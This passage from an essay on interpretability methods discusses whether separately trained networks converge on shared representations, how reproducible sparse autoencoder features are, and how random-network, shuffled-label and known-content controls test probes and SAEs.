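In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, partly because they are wider. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common score, compares the main directions in which two sets of activations vary. Even if two networks produce unrelated noise, their CKA is above zero, and it grows with d/n, the number of units divided by the number of inputs. In the comparison of vision and language models, this ratio reached 8. The neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the number of units.

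Depth inflates both kinds of score. Researchers rarely know which layers should correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each require 900 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the more likely it is that the best score is high by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that images get the wrong ones, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they know the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of meaningless comparisons exceed. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

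max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, for example, and anything below 0.25 becomes 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Even among near neighbours, they found no agreement between networks on how far apart the inputs were. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and they named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also wrote that the convergence in global scores "largely disappears", which is a little strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45.

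Koepke and colleagues questioned whether sharing nearest neighbours shows that two networks are similar. In a set of only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may just be the only other vehicle, so two networks can share that neighbour without having much in common. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision network and a caption about the same model of car for a language model.

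Gröger and colleagues compared the vision network DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama and measured a score of 0.135 on the 1,024 pairs with k = 10, meaning that the two networks shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. The score fell to 0.008 when the neighbours came from a collection of 15 million items. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collection, so its size alone may not explain the decline. When k was always 1 percent of the collection, the score for image and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, which suggests that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is really agreement about broad categories.

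The link between ability and alignment has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and checked whether those that outperformed the best model in the 2024 study followed that study's trend line. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted their alignment worse than guessing the average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). On the two measures closest to plain text prediction, it still had some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). Keeping the vision network fixed could by itself have capped the scores, but the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

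On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, agreement between vision and language models rose as captions got longer but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. By then CKA had reached 83 to 92 percent of the level that two vision networks reach with each other. A stricter score, which correlates all the pairwise distances in one network with those in the other, reached only 51 to 58 percent. Koepke and colleagues say that the models agree on coarse structure but disagree on fine structure. The breakdown by class fits this summary less neatly, because within a single class, where the differences are finest, the same correlation reached 77 to 85 percent of the level for vision networks, well above its value for all photographs together.

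An average can also hide a lot of variation between inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how much vision networks agree about a single image. Selecting images by this measure can raise or lower the alignment between vision networks and language models. A similarity score therefore depends on the inputs as well as the pair of networks, just as a reading of concepts depends on the inputs as well as the network.

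### Translating between embedding spaces

Text encoders are networks that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Two encoders give the same text entirely different numbers. Learning to translate between their embeddings is straightforward if someone has both embeddings for many texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Jha and colleagues, presents vec2vec, a method for learning the translation without information about which embeddings belong to the same text.

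The method trains an adapter for each encoder and a translator that both share, which together map the embeddings into a common space. This is possible partly because of cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an embedding into the other encoder's space and back should return the original. The table shows how well the method translated embeddings from the encoder Granite into the spaces of two others, GTR and GTE. The rank is the position of the correct text when all candidates are sorted by similarity to the translation.

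| Target | Method | Cosine with the correct embedding | Correct text came first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| GTR | optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| GTR | no translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |
| GTE | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| GTE | no translation | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |

Optimal transport, which pairs up two clouds of points so that matched points are as close as possible overall, is a reasonable alternative. For GTE, its average cosine was almost as high as vec2vec's, so the two methods would look about equally good by that measure alone, but optimal transport never ranked the correct text first. This can happen when all the embeddings in a space lie in roughly the same direction, because a translation can then be close to the correct embedding and just as close to thousands of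 others.

This is some of the strongest evidence that separately trained networks can share more than broad categories, because the shapes of the two clouds were enough to match individual texts. But these encoders all read text and do much the same job. Koepke and colleagues object that matching images with text this way has worked only in restricted settings, such as datasets with a hundred classes.

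This is the kind of translation Wentworth expected from early work on the pragmascope, and it doesn't identify separate concepts. Vec2vec can map one encoder's embedding of a text about a pine forest onto the other's even if neither encoder has a separate direction for "pine". Finding such a direction requires an instrument such as a sparse autoencoder, whose own repeatability then matters.

### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

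Regnault judged a type of thermometer by whether instruments of that type agreed with each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the same test to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed.

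The features come out in no particular order, so they have to be matched between the two SAEs. Earlier work paired each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged the similarities. That method lets several features share a partner. If one SAE has features for "pine" and "oak" and the other has only "tree", both "pine" and "oak" would count as matched. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The choice of matching method made little difference to the results.

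Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia shared only 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. A curve fitted to these results levels off above zero, so training a few more SAEs wouldn't have produced a complete list of features.

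Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature would be active, but the feature's cosine with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, and the partner responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would contain the feature.

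Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed, based on two seeds at three layers. According to Paulo and Belrose, more than 90 percent of features recurred in such work on GPT-2, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. When they compared types of SAE on GPT-2, features recurred more often in those trained with a sparsity penalty.

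Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features reduced it. The effect of dictionary size is inconvenient because researchers enlarge the dictionary to find more concepts. Another remedy is to train two SAEs together and push them towards the same features. Paulo and Belrose say this improved TopK SAEs in a 2024 study. But if two SAEs have been trained to agree, their agreement is no longer an independent check on either.

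Agreement can also have a trivial, unnoticed cause. Another team had matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2, with good results. Paulo and Belrose learned from the SAEs' developers at DeepMind that all of these SAEs had started from the same random seed, so the matches may partly reflect that shared start.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not list the features a model "truly" uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It estimates the probability that a feature similar to a given one will reappear in an independently trained SAE. Across many models, layers and types of SAE, stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect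 individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

The unstable features weren't just noise, though. Suppose a concept needs a whole plane to represent it, perhaps because it varies in two ways. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can rebuild any activation in the plane using positive strengths, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. By the 0.7 criterion the two SAEs have no features in common, even though they cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model with known contents to show that SAEs can recover such a space while dividing it differently with each seed.

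An instrument could therefore include a stability estimate for each feature and group the unstable features into larger spaces where possible. Doing so wouldn't establish that the features reflect anything the network learned, since SAEs also return readable features for untrained networks.

### Matching the steep directions of two networks

Wentworth's first proposal for comparing networks used neither activations nor features. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, he suggested comparing how two networks' weights respond to changes in the training data. Imagine the training loss as the height of a landscape, with a position for every possible setting of the weights. Training ends at a low point. From there, the loss rises steeply in some directions, and in others it stays flat. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* explains that the flat directions at such a minimum are those in which a small step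 leaves the network's outputs on the training data unchanged. The steep directions are the ones that the data have pinned down, so they reflect what the network learned. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train two networks with different architectures on the same data until both have zero loss.
2. Find the steepest directions in the first network's landscape.
3. For each of these, work out a small change to the training data that would shift the first network's trained weights in that direction.
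4. Work out how the same change to the data would shift the second network's weights.

Wentworth predicted that the shifts in the second network would roughly match that network's steepest directions. If so, what mattered most in one network would correspond to what mattered most in the other.

He gave a formula for the shifts in reply to a question. Let fₙ be the network's output for training example xₙ, θ the weights, and Lₙ″ the curvature of the loss as a function of that output. Then a small change dx in the data shifts the best weights by an amount dθ that satisfies

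H dθ = −Σₙ (∂fₙ/∂θ) Lₙ″ (∂fₙ/∂xₙ) dxₙ, where H = Σₙ (∂fₙ/∂θ) Lₙ″ (∂fₙ/∂θ).

H, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

The formula may explain why a few misclassified or borderline images dominated Wentworth's trial on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). With the usual loss for a choice between two labels, Lₙ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. An image with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, about 250 times the weight of an image with p = 0.999, which is 0.001. A commenter suggested weighting the images differently, but Wentworth had moved on to other experiments without spending much time on this.

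Another commenter doubted that a positive result would have shown much. If both networks reach zero loss, they behave almost identically on the training data, which the commenter thought would be enough to make their landscapes similar. A better test would use networks that don't reach zero loss, so that any match would appear despite differences in behaviour.

The objection goes too far in one respect. Suppose network A computes 10a·x₁ + b·x₂ with a = 0.1 and b = 1, and network B computes a·x₁ + 10b·x₂ with a = 1 and b = 0.1. Both return x₁ + x₂. Let the training data be two two-pixel pictures, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is 100 times more curved along a than along b in A, and 100 times more curved along b than along a in B. Brightening the first pixel of the first picture shifts only a, which is the direction of highest curvature in A and lowest curvature in B. The prediction therefore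 fails even though the two networks compute the same function.

This example is also a problem for the experiment, because A and B differ only in the scaling of their weights, which shouldn't affect a reading. Ordinary training may keep the scales similar enough for the comparison to work, but that is an extra assumption. Different networks may also rely on different details of a picture. One commenter imagined images that all have a white background, where each network uses its own arbitrary combination of white pixels as a constant. A change to the data calculated for one network would then have little effect on the other.

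Wentworth later tested image generators, which turn a list of numbers into an image, by calculating how changes to the numbers alter the image. He found that distant patches of an image depended strongly on the same few directions in the input and otherwise varied more or less independently. That resembles mediation, one of the two conditions for a natural latent. He described this work as "rough heuristic testing".

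### What could explain convergence

Separately trained networks agree on some things, particularly broad categories. One possible reason, proposed by Wentworth, is that the world itself has a structure that any good predictor must find. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests a version of this idea, that all sufficiently capable models of one environment end up with the same representation because they all have to make consistent predictions. It uses DINO-WM, a type of network that predicts how a scene will change without having to redraw it. The experiments gave some support for the hypothesis, but convergence had limits that depended on the architecture.

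Shared human data could produce much of the same agreement. People decide what to photograph and write about, and they mostly choose things about the size of a person or a house. Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data would be enough to explain why vision and language models agree on categories. One way to test this is to use data from outside everyday life. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared networks on telescope images and spectra of galaxies, and found that larger networks generally agreed more. Captions and everyday photographs therefore can't be the whole explanation, but human choices could still contribute, because people designed the telescopes and chose where to point them. The study also used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which can be high for networks that agree only on rough categories of galaxy.

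The third candidate is training methods, which clearly affect distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) arranges criteria for similarity in a lattice, ordered by which criteria imply others. It finds that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained networks reliably meet. For a simple linear autoencoder, it proves that the training procedure determines whether distances agree from one run to the next, because the procedure selects one of the many invertible matrices that the last layer can undo. If distances agree across most networks, one reason may be that most researchers train them in similar ways. Training methods alone seem less able to explain why a language model and a vision network would both put dogs near wolves.

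The existing comparisons rarely vary one of these causes while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Even if shared data caused the convergence, a pragmascope could still work for the networks people build, since most of them learn from such data. But it would not be guaranteed to work for a network trained on something else.

Even if the world supplies the structure, there may be more than one good way to summarise it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 plan pointed out that cultures and academic fields develop different concepts despite nearly identical brains. The commenter proposed separating the claim that compact summaries support many predictions (the "useful abstraction hypothesis") from the claim that everyone will use the same summaries (the "unique abstraction hypothesis"). Competing schools within one science count against uniqueness. Another commenter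 gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. The translatability theorem guarantees a kind of uniqueness, but only for natural latents and only between agents who make the same predictions.

Wentworth replied to a related comment that minds needn't all use the same concepts. For example, people on an island near the equator may never need a concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. Two people might lack each other's concepts, or one might divide snow into more kinds, but they wouldn't have two intuitive notions of snow that differ only slightly. He thinks this is why a person can learn what a word means from a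 few examples.

Concepts would be much easier to measure if they were discrete, because a slightly inaccurate reading would still identify the right one. The SAE results are only indirect evidence of whether they are. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines between paired features formed two clusters, so most features had either a close counterpart or a largely unrelated one. Discrete concepts would produce this pattern, but the cluster of low values would probably appear anyway, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

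The planes are a harder case for Wentworth. Rotating the three directions by any angle, however small, gives another dictionary that rebuilds the plane equally well, so the individual directions aren't discrete. He could answer that the concept is the plane. A pragmascope would then have to report spaces of several dimensions as well as single directions, and researchers would need a way to decide where one concept's space ends and the next begins.

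## Tests where there is nothing to find

Two thermometers both stuck at 20 °C agree perfectly, so they would pass Regnault's test. Dipping them in ice water would show that they are stuck. Similarly, an SAE or a probe can report trees in every network without responding to anything the networks have learned. Chemists guard against this by running a blank, such as pure solvent, through their apparatus. For neural networks, researchers make blanks by randomising the labels, the network or part of the instrument.

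### Random labels

In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compares them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. If the activations preserve the input, a powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from them, so its success reveals little about the network.

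Their remedy was the control task. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, someone draws a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and gives it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. No network can have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between two accuracies:

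selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model (all figures in percent):

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate, at 97.3 percent, but it learns random labels almost as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2 percent. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on random labels (93.0 percent) than on real ones (92.3 percent).

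Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. Linear probes labelled parts of speech almost as accurately on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3 percent) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent), but their selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied on recognising individual words. This is harder to do in ELMo's second layer, so probes there must have used something else.

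Later papers criticised these control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the ideal probe for a control task would only memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own type of probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but another test had indicated the opposite.

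This criticism seems right, because a probe must read a word's identity from the activation before it can memorise a label for that word. The control accuracy therefore depends on the network too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that avoids tuning probes for selectivity. It measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who has the activations, and a complicated probe makes the message longer.

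A control task can show that a probe reads information from the activations, but not which property that information is about. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline, and go too far in taking a high value to mean that the activations encode the intended property. The probe in the earlier example that learned to detect snow instead of trees could have high selectivity, because it is too simple to memorise random labels.

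### Untrained networks

An SAE learns without labels, so the natural blank for it is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

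- the ordinary trained network
- a network with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix
- a similar network that keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input
- the network as it was before its first training step
- the trained network with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that "tree" never looks the same twice

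To score each SAE feature, a large language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest network, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations also did not clearly separate trained from randomised networks. The description scores separated them better in small networks, where features of the randomised versions scored lower. This fits a 2023 study by Bricken and others, in which such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

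One measure did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the examples in which it was most active and calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A feature active only on "pine" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more general things. In the randomised networks, it tended to stay low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

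A feature is a sign of learning if it covers many different tokens and still fits a description. High entropy alone is not enough. The noise version had high entropy at every layer, but its features had no describable meaning.

Heap and colleagues also give the main defence of SAEs, which is that a random network can preserve structure in its input. For example, the linear change between the two equivalent snow and tree classifiers moved the concept directions but kept each photograph's mixture of snow and tree. A layer with random weights and no ReLU usually makes the same kind of change.

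An SAE that detects "pine" in a random transformer may be correct, because a language model's input already has a separate vector for every token. The information is there in the same way that information about trees is in an image file. But in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with ReLU might also make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

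Results from chess fit this defence. According to Heap and colleagues, another team found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random transformers. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a specific meaning, so even the raw input is partly divided into concepts. A chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or have its own symbol, so more of the structure has to come from training.

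### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number of comparisons. Testing 1,000 irrelevant quantities at the usual 5 percent significance level should produce about 50 false positives.

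*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent for neural networks. It reports running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and looking for correlations between the network's activations and whether the review was positive. Many correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, and a simple probe was more accurate than one would expect from an untrained network.

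A standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. It doesn't help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network. For such cases, the remedy is to run the whole analysis on B random networks with the same architecture and see where the trained network ranks. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

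If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, p rises to 0.095. When applied to probes, a test of this kind removed some false discoveries and made other effects substantially smaller.

Unlike a dead salmon, which can't take in the photographs, a BERT with random weights receives every word of the review, including "terrible" and "wonderful", and passes on much of what it receives. Finding sentiment there with a probe is therefore not necessarily a statistical error, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which someone measures one quantity and makes a claim about another.

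### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had random feature directions that stayed fixed, another had a random encoder, and a third could adjust its feature directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, ordinary SAEs should easily outscore all three.

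In the main results, the restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts by a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts through features.

But most of the closest matches come from the version with adjustable directions, which is not very random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in a layer of 2,304 numbers, the size used here, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this version can still learn a great deal. With directions fixed entirely at random, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 85 percent. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 in the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs.

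The classification result is harder to dismiss, because even with fixed random directions, the best single feature classified texts with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance, much as some part of the salmon's brain was bound to match the photographs. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general.

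### Probes that follow the wrong cue

A probe can also detect a real signal that is not the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built such probes deliberately. They trained an ordinary probe for "horse" on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without, using activations from ResNet50, an image classifier. They then collected 50 photographs without horses that this probe had classified as showing horses, and trained a new probe using those photographs as its examples of horses.

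The new probe was trained without any horses labelled as horses. But across 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the real concept with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

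Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute the overlap to cues that accompany the concept but aren't part of it, such as grass around a horse. Some of the overlap may instead reflect real resemblance, since a probe could mistake a cow for a horse because of its legs and fur as well as the field around it. The ordinary probes also captured something of the concept. When the team moved activations along the probe's "dog" direction, the scores for dog breeds rose about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected for an irrelevant direction.

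They propose three kinds of measurement to replace plain accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on photographs in which a random background replaces the original one. It fell from 82.9 to 55.1 percent for ordinary probes.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Ordinary probes scored 0.16.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little a reading changes when someone alters the picture in a way that shouldn't matter, such as mirroring it.

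For a probe direction v of length one and a change Δz in the activation, robustness is

R = 1 − |v·Δz| / |Δz|,

averaged over pictures.

The fall in hard accuracy is the best evidence that backgrounds matter, although a pasted background might also confuse the network itself. Training a probe to match the outlines of objects raised hard accuracy to 59.0 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy to 63.3 percent. Using the same weights at every position in the image improved these figures to 60.7 and 72.8 percent. Neither type of probe comes close to detecting concepts reliably when the background is random.

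The segmentation and robustness measurements also need tests where there is nothing to find. A probe that spread its positive evidence evenly over the picture would have a segmentation score equal to the share of the picture that the object fills, so a score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing that share. The problem is worse for robustness, because a direction that detects nothing would typically look more robust than an ordinary probe. In a layer with 100,000 numbers, roughly the size used here, a randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to any given change and would typically score 0.997, while ordinary probes scored 0.989 for mirroring and 0.938 for new backgrounds.

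### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A tool that does better than a blank might still do no better than a simpler tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAE features correspond to a model's concepts, a probe built from a few of them should do better than a probe on raw activations when data is scarce or faulty. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on the front page, mainly using the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task they chose the features that differed most between the two groups of texts, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear probe on how strongly those features were active.

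The comparison simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data, so that no method could be chosen after seeing the test results. This procedure was run with five ordinary methods, and again with SAE probes added to the choice. Adding SAE probes made the results slightly worse when there was plenty of balanced data, and made no meaningful difference on average when there were few examples or the groups were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with ordinary linear probes, SAE probes also gave no advantage when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

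One feature that seemed to represent living rooms illustrates this last weakness. It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. On French versions it scored 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all, so "living room" was too broad a name for it.

How well SAEs appear to perform also depends on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of each text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use all the tokens, the probes won on 19.6 percent of a set of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

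SAEs helped find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. One SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation, so anyone who inspected it could have found the same flaw.

None of this shows that SAE features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. An ordinary probe also learns from labels for the task it is tested on, whereas the SAE learned its dictionary without labels. Performing worse than ordinary probes removes one argument for SAEs, but a list of concepts could be accurate without being the best way to predict a particular label.

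### Choosing a better blank

If random networks preserve structure in their inputs, a good blank should keep that structure and remove only what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, including randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. Each tests something different. For example, keeping the embeddings and randomising everything after them tests whether the concept could already be read at the input.

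The list also includes rotating the activations at random. This is a suitable negative control for claims about individual units, but not for claims about what linear probes can decode, because a rotation doesn't change that.

Shuffled-label tests can be refined in a similar way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position. Position alone cannot explain the probes' performance, because all 50 did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.284 in one model and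 0.263 in the other, on a scale where a perfect score is 0.5 above guessing.

The same method would show that the snow probe detects only snow. If someone shuffled the "tree" labels separately among the snowy photographs and the snowless ones, the probe would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. But the method can test only for cues that somebody has thought of.

If an instrument scores higher on a trained network than on a well-matched random one, it is responding to something that training put there. This doesn't establish that the network uses what the instrument found, or that the instrument labels it correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such tests "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of one network can all pass. For example, two SAEs that share fewer than half of their features could both pass against the same random network.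 Tests on networks with nothing to find also reveal only false alarms, not omissions, so an instrument that returned an empty list for every network would pass all of them.

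## Tests on networks whose contents are known

A chemist can find out how much an instrument misses by testing it on a reference sample, such as water with a weighed amount of lead added. If the instrument reads 8 micrograms per litre when the sample contains 10, the chemist knows the error and can correct later readings, provided the error is stable. The test works because the chemist knows the lead content from weighing it, independently of the instrument.

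Researchers are most certain of what a network contains when they put it there themselves, less certain when a theory predicts it, and least certain when they infer it from the network's task.

### Networks built from programs

*Tracr* (2023) compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without training. For example, the program might compute the fraction of letters so far that are x. Whoever compiled it knows which numbers in the network represent "this letter is an x" and which represent the fraction, so an instrument that doesn't find them is wrong.

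Compiled networks are unusual. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero and that the features never overlap. A measurement method might do well on them by exploiting the zeros.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more ordinary transformers to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they made interchange interventions on both the program and the network, copying a step's result from the run on one input into the run on another. They penalised the network whenever its output then differed from the program's. A network can pass this test even if parts not assigned to any step also affect its output, so they intervened on those parts too and penalised any resulting change in the output.

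The weights of the collection's 86 networks resemble those of ordinarily trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. In 11 tasks, the team removed the parts that an automated method had classified as irrelevant, and the effect on accuracy was closer to that in ordinary networks than the effect in compiled networks was. Tests on the collection also found a clear difference between two methods of locating a computation (p ≈ 0.0004), which an earlier comparison had barely distinguished.

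SAEs are supposed to separate features that overlap. Gupta and colleagues did not test them, because each network performs only one task and has too few features for any to overlap.

### Known features in synthetic activations

An SAE reads only activations, so it can be tested on artificial ones made without a network. Someone can choose a list of directions, add up a few of them at random strengths, and give the SAE only the sums. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 directions in activations of 100 numbers, with an average of 20 directions active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, matching the true values, which nobody would know for a real network.

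When all directions were active equally often, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its features.

In a more realistic version, the most frequent directions were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four designs still accounted for 71 percent of the variance. The most common 8 percent of directions produce more than half of all activity here, so an SAE can rebuild most of an activation without recovering the rest. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found all the directions.

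How many features an SAE recovers depends heavily on how the sample is made. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs generally can't recover every feature unless the true features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a different training algorithm recovered nearly all the features, but each activation contained only three.

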